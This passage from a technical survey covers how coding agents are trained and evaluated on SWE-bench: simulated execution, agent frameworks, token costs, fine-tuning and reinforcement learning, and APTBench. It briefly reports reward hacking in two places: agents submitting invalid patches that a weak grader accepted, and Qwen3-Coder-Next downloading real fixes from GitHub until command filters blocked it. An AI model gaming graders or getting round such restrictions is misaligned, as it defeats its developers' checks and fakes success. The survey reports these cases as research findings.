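*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) went further by not running the projects' code during training. The system still carries out an agent's simple commands, such as listing, searching and editing files, because these don't need the project's libraries. When the agent tries to run a program, a language model predicts the output, including any error messages. When the agent submits its patch, another language model writes a test report and decides whether the patch passes.

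Both models were trained on records of agents working in real containers, so the method still needs containers to produce training data. To make a prediction, each model receives the issue, the agent's changes so far, the command, the relevant code and the gold patch, which the agent never receives.

The main benefit is more training material. Ordinary training can't use projects that nobody can get running, but a simulator needs only their code and tests. Sun and colleagues collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories this way, compared with 6,500 tasks from 1,429 repositories in SWE-rebench, the largest container-based set in their comparison. The developer has to run the simulators instead of containers, and in these experiments the simulators were large models with 32 or 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

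Simulated output made agents less successful. Sun and colleagues gave the same agent either real or predicted output while it worked on SWE-bench Verified, and graded all its patches with real tests.

| Source of the output the agent saw | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Real execution | 68.4% |
| Simulator with 72 billion parameters | 60.2% |
| GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model | 59.4% |
| Simulator with 32 billion parameters | 55.2% |

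Predicted output may be no better than none. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a plain Ubuntu system with the repository but without the project's libraries. Across four models and three benchmarks, resolve rates fell by 7.1 points on average, close to the 8.2 points lost with the better simulator. The largest drop was 13.9 points, while GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four models, lost only 3 to 4. The two experiments used different models and frameworks, so comparing them cannot show whether predicted output helps. Agents may lose so little because, as *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found, the results of running code often fail to lead them to a correct fix, even when those results reveal an error.

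Simulated grading is a more serious problem. The larger grading model in SWE-World agreed with the real tests on 77% of attempts, and 22% of the patches it passed were wrong. Zeng and colleagues built a grader that receives the gold patch and searches the repository for evidence before it judges a patch. Given one correct and one incorrect patch, it would score the correct one higher about 81% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 72% of the time on a benchmark with several programming languages.

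Training can tolerate many of these mistakes. Sun and colleagues' model trained on 5,700 attempts from SWE-World resolved 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on 5,700 attempts from real containers resolved 51.4%. Zeng and colleagues' model reached 62.0% with their grader and 62.4% with real tests. But a weak grader can ruin the training. When Sun and colleagues used a grading model that gave its verdict without reasoning first, the agent learned to submit short, invalid patches that the grader accepted. *EnvSimBench* (2026) says developers of simulated environments have hardly examined this risk.

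A benchmark score has much less room for error, since leading models often differ by only a few points. Both teams evaluated their finished agents by running real tests in containers.

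## Agent frameworks: SWE-agent, Agentless and mini-SWE-agent

The agent framework determines what the model can do in the container, how much output it gets back and when it has to stop. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe an agent as a model coupled with this software, which they call an execution harness. (The evaluation harness, which grades the patch, is a separate program.)

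### The loop

Most frameworks repeat the same few steps. mini-SWE-agent, which the SWE-bench team announced in July 2025, does this in about 100 lines of Python. SWE-bench's post on GPT-5 (2025) prints the code and the settings:

1. The framework sends the model a prompt with the issue, some advice on how to work and the required format for replies.
2. The model replies with its reasoning and one command.
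3. The framework runs the command in the container, and stops it after 60 seconds if it has not finished.
4. The framework adds the reply and the output to the conversation, then sends the whole conversation to the model again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model submits its patch, or until the attempt reaches 250 steps or $3.

If a reply contains no command or several, the framework sends back an error message and the loop continues.

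The rule for unfinished attempts can change a model's score substantially. In the 2025 code, an attempt that reaches a limit returns no patch, while SWE-agent submits whatever edits the model has made by then. Dan and colleagues also submit the existing edits when their 50-minute limit runs out. In their tests, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's attempts reached the limit, and 65 of those passed. If unfinished attempts had counted as failures, the model's score would have been about 85% instead of 94.9%.

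### SWE-agent: commands made for a model

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) found that models had trouble with an ordinary Linux shell, or command line. A keyword search could return many irrelevant lines, and file-editing commands gave no feedback about the change. A model has to process all the text it receives, while a person can ignore what they don't need. The team therefore added a small set of new commands to the shell.

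Three of SWE-agent's commands search for file names or text. If there are more than 50 results, they list none and suggest a narrower search. The `open` command shows 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The `edit` command replaces a range of lines and then shows the result. A linter (a program that checks code for mistakes such as a missing bracket) checks each edit. If it finds a serious error, SWE-agent discards the edit, shows the model the error and asks it to try again. For the username bug, an agent could find `validators.py`, open it and replace one line in each validator.

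SWE-agent also shortens the conversation. It keeps the last five outputs in full and reduces each older one to a single line.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench, while the same model without tools resolved 1.31%. To find out which parts of SWE-agent helped, Yang and colleagues ran an ablation, changing one part at a time and rerunning the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite.

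| Version of SWE-agent, with GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Edits accepted without the linter's check | 15.0% |
| All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
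| Ordinary shell only | 11.0% |

The edit command mattered most. Even with it, 51.7% of attempts on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that fell to 57.2% after one failure.

Agents did worse with a search tool that showed results one at a time, as many text editors do for people, than with no search commands. Agents with this tool went through every match and used up their budget or the space in their context (the text a model can take in at once).

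The worked example made a difference of only five tasks, which could be chance, while the edit command made a difference of 23. The team developed the commands around GPT-4 Turbo, so another model might need different ones.

### Agentless: a fixed sequence of steps

*PatchPilot* (2025) divides frameworks by whether the model or a human designer plans the work. In SWE-agent and OpenHands, the model chooses each step. OpenHands is an open-source framework that started as OpenDevin, an alternative to the commercial agent Devin.

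Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, doubted that the models of the time could plan well enough. An agent might take 30 or 40 turns, and one wrong turn could mislead all the later ones. They wrote a fixed sequence instead, in which the model answers a series of narrow questions and never chooses a command:

1. Locate. The model gets a tree of the repository's file names and picks suspicious files. A separate search finds files with code similar in meaning to the issue, and Agentless combines the two lists and keeps three files. From an outline of these files, the model picks classes and functions. It then reads their code and chooses the places to edit, doing this last step four times.
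2. Repair. For each of the four sets of places, the model writes 10 patches. Each patch consists of a piece of existing code and its replacement.
3. Select. The model writes up to 40 tests that try to reproduce the bug. Agentless runs them on the unfixed code, discards those that do not show the bug, and keeps the most common one. It then uses this test and the project's existing tests to choose among the 40 patches.

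With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent with the same model resolved 55 at an average of $2.53. Of the $0.70 for Agentless, about $0.15 went to locating the bug, $0.29 to writing patches and $0.26 to choosing one.

| How Agentless chose among the patches | Tasks resolved, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| The most common patch | 77 |
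| The most common patch among those that broke the fewest existing tests | 81 |
| The same, with the new test as a further filter | 96 |
| A perfect choice every time | 126 |

The new tests helped even though many were wrong. For 213 tasks, Agentless generated a test that reproduced the bug, but the gold patch passed only 94 of these tests. When none of the patches passed the new test, Agentless did not use it.

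A fixed sequence has trouble when the issue gives no clue about where the bug is. Commercial agents did better on those tasks, and Xia and colleagues suggest this is because the agents can keep searching. Adapting the sequence to another programming language also takes extra engineering.

The advantage of Agentless is that the model does not need to be able to use tools. OpenAI used it to report scores for GPT-4o and o1, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still used a simplified version in late 2025.

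### mini-SWE-agent: only a shell

mini-SWE-agent drops SWE-agent's special commands. The model gets a shell, called bash, and has to search and edit with standard Linux commands. It could fix both lines of the username bug with one command:

```bash
sed -i 's/@+-]+\$/@+-]+\\Z/' django/contrib/auth/validators.py
```

Each command runs in a new shell, so changing folders in one command doesn't affect the next. If the output is 10,000 characters or longer, the framework shows only the first and last 5,000 and suggests trying a narrower command.

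GPT-4 Turbo resolved only 11% of SWE-bench Lite with a shell-only agent similar to mini-SWE-agent. mini-SWE-agent itself reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025, and 97% with Claude Opus 5 in 2026. The two sets of tasks differ, but most of a gain this large must come from better models.

The default view of SWE-bench's Verified leaderboard now uses mini-SWE-agent, which gives every model the same prompt and the same shell. The set-up is simple, but the prompt still helps the model by recommending that it find the relevant files, reproduce the bug, fix it, and test the fix. Version 1 of the framework extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses tool calling, a structured format that developers train models to produce. Scores from the two versions are not necessarily comparable, according to SWE-bench.

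### How much the framework changes the score

*LAGO* (2026) reports that published scores for a single model on SWE-bench Verified range from 25% to 62%, depending on the framework and the amount of context. In 2025, Brand and Denain listed three pairs of scores that became common examples of this effect:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% with SWE-agent | 33.2% with Agentless |
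| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% with a custom framework |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% with Epoch AI's tools | 57.6% with Agentless |

The tests in each pair differed in more than their tools. Agentless writes 40 patches and picks one, while SWE-agent makes a single attempt. Anthropic's custom framework for Claude 3.7 also made several attempts and picked one. Anthropic also left out 11 tasks, which could explain about 1.4 points of the gap if it excluded them only when calculating the higher score. For DeepSeek R1, Epoch AI ran one test and DeepSeek ran the other. Epoch AI's set-up used SWE-agent's tools, which some models often failed to call correctly, and each such failure ended the attempt. R1's low score may therefore reflect its use of those tools more than its ability to fix bugs.

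The version of a framework matters too. Xia and colleagues report 38.8% for GPT-4o with Agentless, 5.6 points above the score in the table.

Dan and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison in 2026, testing three models on the same 642 tasks with one attempt per task and the same time limit. Pi and OpenCode are frameworks with separate tools for reading, searching and editing.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
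|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The two stronger models resolved nearly every task with all three frameworks, so the choice of framework could make little difference to their scores. The score of Inkling, the weakest model, varied by 7.5 points across the frameworks.

Harder tasks and frameworks built for a particular model can produce larger gaps. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares Terminus 2, which offers only a command line, with Codex, OpenAI's framework. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran similar comparisons on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent.

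| Model | Tested by | Command line only | Developer's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | CAIS | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | CAIS | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | CAIS | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Vals AI | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Vals AI | 88.6% | 85.8% |

A model does not always score highest in its developer's own framework. In CAIS's tests, the smallest model with Codex beat the largest model without it, but in Vals AI's tests, models scored lower in their developers' frameworks. They also finished much sooner. GPT-5.5 took under 2 minutes per task in Codex and about 7 in mini-SWE-agent, so the models may have done less work.

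Frameworks also affect which tasks a model resolves. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five frameworks on SWE-bench Lite, all using GPT-4o. The best framework resolved 147 tasks. Together the five resolved 184 different tasks, but only 52 were resolved by every framework. Some of this variation is due to chance, because repeated runs of one framework also resolve different tasks.

### Epoch AI's upgrade of February 2026

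Epoch AI changed its framework on 12 February 2026, and the scores of the models it retested rose. The earlier framework used SWE-agent's tools. The new one is a simple loop with a shell and two editing tools, one modelled on Anthropic's and the other on OpenAI's. Epoch AI chose these because many other developers have adopted them. After each turn, the framework shows the model how many tokens it has left.

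Epoch AI raised the token limits and changed the software environments when it introduced the new tools, so scores from before and after would not show how much the tools alone contributed. Epoch AI writes in its list of changes that performance improved "significantly", but gives no such scores. The default chart now leaves out results from before the upgrade so that readers do not mistake the improvement for progress in the models.

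The next day, Epoch AI added Claude Code (Anthropic's framework) and Codex as separate options. It did not expect this to affect existing scores.

### Where the money goes

Most of the tokens in an attempt are text that the model has already read. Each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. If the first prompt has p tokens and each turn adds a tokens, then n calls read

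n × p + a × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in all. With a prompt of 3,000 tokens and 1,000 more per turn, 40 calls read 900,000 tokens and 80 calls read 3.4 million. Doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the reading.

Caching makes this cheaper because the company running the model stores its processed form of the earlier conversation and charges less when the next call starts with the same text. As *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, this lowers the price but not the number of tokens. In the coding sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) analysed, cached text made up 94.75% of all tokens and the model's output 0.36%.

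Sending the model less text does not always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool output. The bill rose by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

Long attempts often fail. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands, four times per task. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept viewing and editing the same files. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on tasks that no model resolved than on tasks that every model resolved. For GPT-5, the difference was less than half a million.

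Vals AI published these costs for SWE-bench Verified in September 2026, all with mini-SWE-agent. The last column multiplies the cost per task by 500.

| Model | Tasks resolved | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 1.09 million | $1.29 | $645 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 0.76 million | $0.10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 0.51 million | $1.15 | $575 |
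| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 0.72 million | $2.05 | $1,025 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | 0.78 million | $0.04 | $20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 5.92 million | $2.19 | $1,095 |

The price per token explains most of the differences in cost. Claude Fable 5 used slightly fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Luna but cost about 50 times as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the exception, since it was expensive mainly because it used many tokens. Dan and colleagues paid an average of $2.30 to $3 per task on SWE-Bench Pro V2 for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

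The framework can change token use and cost even when it hardly changes the score. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per resolved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $0.67 per task in Claude Code and $1.92 in mini-SWE-agent.

Making several attempts multiplies these costs. Generating 40 patches with Agentless was affordable because each one took a single short request. Ten full attempts with Claude Opus 5 would cost about $13 per task, not counting the cost of choosing among them.

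### One framework for all models, or the best for each

The original SWE-bench leaderboard accepts any system as a valid way to fix an issue, including ones that make many attempts and review their own patches. But the team had mainly wanted to compare language models, and when the systems differ, readers can't tell whether a high score comes from the model or the software around it. This is the main argument for giving every model the same simple framework, as Vals AI and CAIS also do. Such a test is also cheap for others to repeat. A full run with GPT-5 mini took about an hour and a half and cost $18.

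The main objection to a shared framework is that it does not suit every model equally. Brand and Denain note that developers optimise their models for particular frameworks, and a model trained on one set of tools may do badly with another. CAIS's results show how large the penalty can be. Results from a shared framework also reveal little about the products people use, since most programmers do not work with mini-SWE-agent. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the official leaderboard's use of one prompt for every model is important for fairness but does not measure the quality of the different frameworks.

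Letting each developer choose an agent framework brings back the problem of the 2025 comparisons, which compared a score from a single attempt with one from the best of many. Reports of such scores should include the number of attempts and the cost.

The two effects may not be completely separable. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. For both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, at least one framework solved each task, but the best framework varied by task.

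For this reason, Dan and colleagues report scores for systems, each defined by its model, its framework and how much reasoning the model may do. Epoch AI uses its simple loop by default and lists results from Claude Code and Codex separately, so readers can compare models in the same framework and see how a model does in its developer's own framework.

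## Post-trained models: from SWE-Llama to DeepSWE

A framework can only run the commands that a model writes correctly, and pretraining does not reliably teach a model to write them. Given Grosse's report about usernames, a base model might well continue with a comment from another developer, since comments usually follow reports on a tracker. An agent has to do more than continue the text:

- follow a long prompt that sets out the task, the tools and the format for replies
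- write each tool call in that format, then wait for the output
- use the output, including error messages, to choose the next step, over dozens of turns
- recognise when the work is finished, and submit it.

Small weaknesses compound over a long attempt. If a model gets the format right on 95% of turns and a single mistake ends the attempt, its chance of getting through 40 turns is 0.95^40, or 13%. At 99% accuracy, the chance is 67%. mini-SWE-agent and some other frameworks let the model try again after a mistake, but the model still has to respond correctly to the error message.

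Even a model that can follow instructions may fail at this. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct in OpenHands. The 32-billion-parameter version resolved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified and got stuck in 29.4% of tasks, repeating the same action three times in a row. Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct is already post-trained, but papers on agent training usually call it the "base model" because their own training starts from it.

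### SWE-Llama: learning to write a patch

Jimenez and colleagues had a similar problem in 2023, although their test involved no tools. They wanted to include open models, but only Meta's CodeLlama models could take such long prompts. The unmodified models could not follow the detailed instructions and typically produced placeholder text or unrelated code. The team therefore fine-tuned two of them, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, by training them further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and called the results SWE-Llama.

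Each example contained instructions, an issue and the relevant files, followed by the gold patch, which the model learned to predict. The team left out examples longer than 30,000 tokens, which reduced the set from 19,000 to about 10,000.

To save memory, the team used a method called LoRA, which keeps the original model fixed and trains a small addition to it. If W is a d × d table of the model's parameters, LoRA replaces it with

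W + B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 5,000 and r = 16, this means training 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The team applied LoRA only to the model's attention layers, which relate each token to others in the text.

With keyword search, both sizes of SWE-Llama resolved 0.70% of the full benchmark, or 16 tasks. They had learned the patch format fairly well. The larger model's patches applied in 54% of tasks, compared with 43% for Claude 2. When the prompt contained exactly the files to edit, it resolved 91 tasks, not far behind Claude 2's 110. Keyword search lowered its score much more than Claude 2's, probably because its training prompts had always contained the relevant files.

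### Collecting tasks for training

A gold patch shows the result of a developer's work but not the searching and testing that led to it. To teach a model those steps, its trainers need records of agents at work, and they need tasks with working environments to produce those records.

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym in much the same way as SWE-bench, but from 11 other Python projects. They collected 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 projects, then set up environments for the 11 projects partly by hand. This took about 200 hours of human work and produced 2,438 usable tasks.

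*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) built tasks from commits, so it didn't need human-written issues. A language model wrote tests for commits that lacked suitable ones, and wrote the issues, using the failing tests to make them specific. For training, these issues worked about as well as real ones. A model trained on 400 trajectories from real issues resolved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on 400 from model-written issues resolved 27.8%.

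*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) set up one environment for the latest version of each project and planted bugs in it. Some bugs came from a language model rewriting a function, some from a program making random changes such as removing a loop, and some from undoing old pull requests. *SWE-smith* kept a bug only if it made a passing test fail. It left out Django and the other SWE-bench projects to avoid training on the test, but in Django the same method could change `\Z` back to `$` in the username patterns, which would make the tests with a trailing newline fail. All the tasks from a project share one image, which saves storage. The whole set cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of human work.

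| | SWE-Gym | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,438 | 8,135, of which 4,578 used for training | 50,137 |
| Source of the bugs | Merged pull requests | Commits | Mostly planted |
| Author of the issues | Developers | A language model | A language model |
| Storage for environments | 6 TB | 4 TB for the training tasks | 295 GB |
| Trajectories used for training | 491 | 3,321 | 5,016 |
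| Score on SWE-bench Verified after training | 20.6% | 34.4% | 40.2% |

Later sets are far larger. SWE-Universe reached about a million tasks, according to *SWE-MILE* (2026). Faulty tasks are easier to miss when they are generated automatically, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that careless methods let in environments that never run the intended tests.

### Learning from successful attempts

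The scores in the table all come from models with 32 billion parameters that started at about 7%. All three teams used a method called rejection sampling fine-tuning:

1. Run a stronger model, the teacher, on the tasks and record its trajectories.
2. Run the tests and discard the trajectories that failed.
3. Fine-tune the weaker model, the student, to predict what the teacher wrote at each turn.

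SWE-smith's teacher was mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts. The team kept at most three successes per task, because too many examples of easy tasks made the student worse. Students benefit from the teacher's reasoning as well as its commands. When Jain and colleagues removed the reasoning from the trajectories, their student's score fell from 34.4% to 30.4%.

These scores are not a fair comparison of the three task sets because the teachers and the numbers of trajectories differed. With only 500 trajectories and older teachers, the SWE-smith student reached 28.2%, still well above SWE-Gym's 20.6% from a similar number. But much of SWE-smith's lead came from more trajectories and a better teacher.

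### DeepSWE-Preview: tests as a reward

Rejection sampling makes no use of failed attempts. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, by making the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Together AI, a cloud company, and a research team called Agentica used it to train DeepSWE-Preview, as described in Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025). (A benchmark that appears in the results for *Kimi K3* is also called DeepSWE.)

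The starting model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which was already post-trained and could reason before answering. The tasks were about 4,500 from R2E-Gym. Each training step went like this:

1. The system chose 64 tasks and started 8 containers for each, or 512 in all.
2. In each container, the model worked on the task with a shell, a search tool, a file editor and a command to finish.
3. The system ran a selection of the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The reward was 1 if all of them passed within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.
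4. The system compared the eight rewards for each task and adjusted the model.

The comparison is a variant of a method called GRPO. Each attempt gets the value

A_i = r_i − (the average reward of the other seven attempts)

where r_i is its own reward. If two of the eight attempts pass, each success gets 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and each failure gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. If all eight fail, every value is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. This may be why the team saw little improvement when it tried SWE-Gym and SWE-smith instead, since the model often failed every attempt at a task.

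The training ignored attempts that reached a time or length limit, even if the patch was correct. The team wanted to reward only deliberate submissions, because an agent may produce a correct patch by accident and go on editing unrelated files, and a reward would reinforce that behavior. During training, the model began to check edge cases and run the project's existing tests, although the team did not explicitly reward either.

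After 200 training steps, DeepSWE's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42.2%, averaged over 16 runs. The 59% in the announcement came from making 16 attempts per task and using other models to choose among them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured a smaller gain, from 23.9% to 34.4%.

### Running the containers for training

At 512 attempts per step, 200 steps make 102,400 attempts, about as many as 200 full runs of SWE-bench Verified. Training took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The team ran several experiments at once, with thousands of containers open, and Docker crashed. The team then switched to Kubernetes, which spreads containers across many machines. Each machine had about 200 processor cores and more than 6 TB of fast storage.

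Other developers work on a larger scale. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that can run tens of thousands of containers at once, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on about 120,000 environments.

### Qwen3-Coder-Next: several stages of training

The DeepSWE team also tried fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on Claude's trajectories before reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning then brought no improvement after 100 steps. Sun and colleagues combined the two successfully in experiments with simulated environments, where fine-tuning raised a model's score from 6.2% to 52.0% and reinforcement learning added another 3 points.

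Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next is a stronger open model that combines them. The best open models now score far higher, but the Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes its training in detail. The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, which makes it cheap to run. The team made about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages by planting bugs, and more by collecting pull requests. The training then had four stages:

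1. Mid-training, which continues pretraining on more relevant text. The team trained the base model on trillions of tokens, including about 600 billion tokens of repository code, along with pull requests and successful agent trajectories.
2. Fine-tuning on instructions and checked trajectories.
3. Further training of separate copies for software engineering, web development and other work.
4. Distillation, in which a single model learns to imitate these specialised copies.

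The team trained the software engineering copy with reinforcement learning on tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. It rewarded the model for completing the task and penalized it for running out of turns and for badly formed tool calls. During training, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130.

Rewarding passed tests also encouraged cheating. The team had removed later commits from the repositories, but as the model improved, it learned to reconnect to GitHub and download the real fix. Cutting off the internet would have stopped agents from installing libraries, so the team blocked any command that contained both a link to a repository and a word such as `git` or `curl`. The team then checked trajectories by hand and found that the cheating had effectively stopped.

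The finished model resolved 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, 71.1% with mini-SWE-agent and 71.3% with OpenHands. Its training data included trajectories from all three, so these results do not show how well it would perform with a framework absent from that data.

### Training for one framework

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared models trained from Qwen3-32B in four frameworks. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that each model resolved. The OpenHands scores for the three trained models are published figures, and the team measured the rest.

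| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |

SWE-Lego, trained on trajectories from OpenHands, did worse in OpenCode than Qwen3-32B, the model it started from. It wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not parse, so most attempts contained no usable action. In every other case, the trained model beat Qwen3-32B, though often by much less than in OpenHands.

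Some of the variation between frameworks existed before fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B, the model without fine-tuning, has a best score 3.6 times its worst, a larger ratio than for SERA-32B or Nex-N1. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude from the smaller variation in Qwen3-32B's scores that fine-tuning causes the differences, but that variation is smaller only in percentage points.

They also argue that models learn one framework's way of planning and do badly in frameworks that require a different one. Two of the trained models scored only about 2 points higher when asked to write a plan first. Plans from stronger models helped much more, but those plans may contain part of the solution, so the gain is weak evidence about why the trained models do badly.

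Tool-call formats are easier to test. The Qwen team checked whether models could follow the formats of five coding tools. GLM-4.7 succeeded every time with one format and never with another, while GPT-5.2's success rate ranged from 14% to 84% across formats. With the same amount of training data, the team's own model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified when the data covered more formats.

### What the score says about the base model

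DeepSWE-Preview and all the models in the table above have the same pretraining. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* describes another version of Qwen3-32B, which was fine-tuned on 155,000 successful trajectories and reached 59.4%. Scores for this one starting model range from under 30% to almost 60% depending on later training, even in frameworks that suit the models. If one finished model outscores another, that does not show that its base model was better.

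Much of what this training adds seems to be skill at working as an agent. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested the SWE-smith student on a different task, writing a missing method in Django. The student beat the model it started from inside SWE-agent, but not when both models received the code directly and had no tools.

To compare base models fairly, a developer could give each the same post-training and then run the benchmark. But repeating this throughout pretraining takes a lot of compute, and the chosen method might suit one model better than another. The Qwen team mixed a small amount of instruction data into mid-training to track the model's progress on later tasks before post-training began.

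## APTBench: testing base models during pretraining

Developers would like to score a model's checkpoints, the copies saved at intervals during pretraining, to see whether a choice of training data or design helps with fixing bugs. But each checkpoint needs its own post-training before an issue-fixing benchmark can score it end to end.

### The cost of tracking 20 checkpoints

Suppose a developer wants 20 such scores from one pretraining run. Two recent experiments suggest realistic sizes for the fine-tuning and the evaluation. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, compared three base models by fine-tuning each on 16.8 billion tokens. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) made three attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The table assumes 250,000 tokens per attempt, in the middle of Epoch AI's range.

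| | One checkpoint | 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of post-training | 16.8 billion | 336 billion |
| Attempts at tasks | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| Tokens used in the attempts | 375 million | 7.5 billion |

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the 20 post-trainings would need about 6 × 10²² operations. If a GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, they would take 42,000 GPU-hours and cost $84,000. The agent runs would add only $3,000 at 10 cents per attempt, the price of DeepSeek V4 Pro in Vals AI's tests.

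Whether this is too much depends on the size of the pretraining run. The 336 billion tokens are about 3% of a run on 10 trillion tokens, but they would add two thirds to a trial run on 500 billion. Developers who want to compare data mixes need several trial runs, and they get each result only after post-training is finished.

### Why most base models score zero

Skipping post-training would save most of the money, but base models rarely complete the agent loop. Yu and colleagues ran six of them on SWE-bench Verified, and five resolved no tasks. These five included DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose post-trained version resolves 80.6%, and the base model of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, whose post-trained version resolves 38.8%. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B, resolved 20.2%, although its post-trained version ranks only fourth among the six. The team thinks Qwen's training data probably included more text in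 the format agents use.

Scores near zero also make progress hard to detect. If a checkpoint resolves 0.1% of tasks on average, its chance of resolving none of 500 is 0.999^500, or 61%. A later checkpoint with twice that rate still has a 37% chance of scoring zero.

### How APTBench turns agents' work into questions

APTBench, which Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University released in October 2025, uses questions that a base model can answer by continuing a text. Qin and colleagues made 3,727 questions about software engineering and 2,255 about research on the web. The software questions come in eight types, each testing one part of an agent's work.

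| Question | Number | Source | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up: choose the plan | 437 | Instructions of research projects on GitHub | The right plan with steps moved, removed or added |
| Set-up: write the next command | 1,084 | The same instructions | None |
| Set-up: choose the cure for an error | 147 | Closed issues of these projects | The right cure with steps moved, removed or added |
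| Bug fixing: choose the next step | 243 | Successful attempts from SWE-smith | Later steps of the same attempt |
| Bug fixing: write the next command | 241 | The same attempts | None |
| Bug fixing: locate the bug | 283 | SWE-bench Lite | Three other pieces of the same file |
| Bug fixing: choose the patch | 232 | SWE-bench Lite | Models' patches that failed the tests |
| Bug fixing: choose the test | 1,060 | SWE-bench Lite | Models' tests that did not reproduce the bug |

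In a question about location, the right answer is the stretch of code from the first line that the gold patch changes to the last. For the username bug, that stretch runs from one username pattern in `validators.py` to the other. The three wrong options are stretches that overlap with it. The prompt starts with three solved examples, because a base model picks up the format of an answer more easily from examples than from instructions. The issue and the four options follow, and the prompt ends with "The bug code snippet is (". The model continues with a letter, and a random guess is right 25% of the time.

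The options overlap, so a wrong option can also contain faulty code. In this example, a stretch of code that started a few lines earlier could include both patterns, and a programmer might reasonably choose it.

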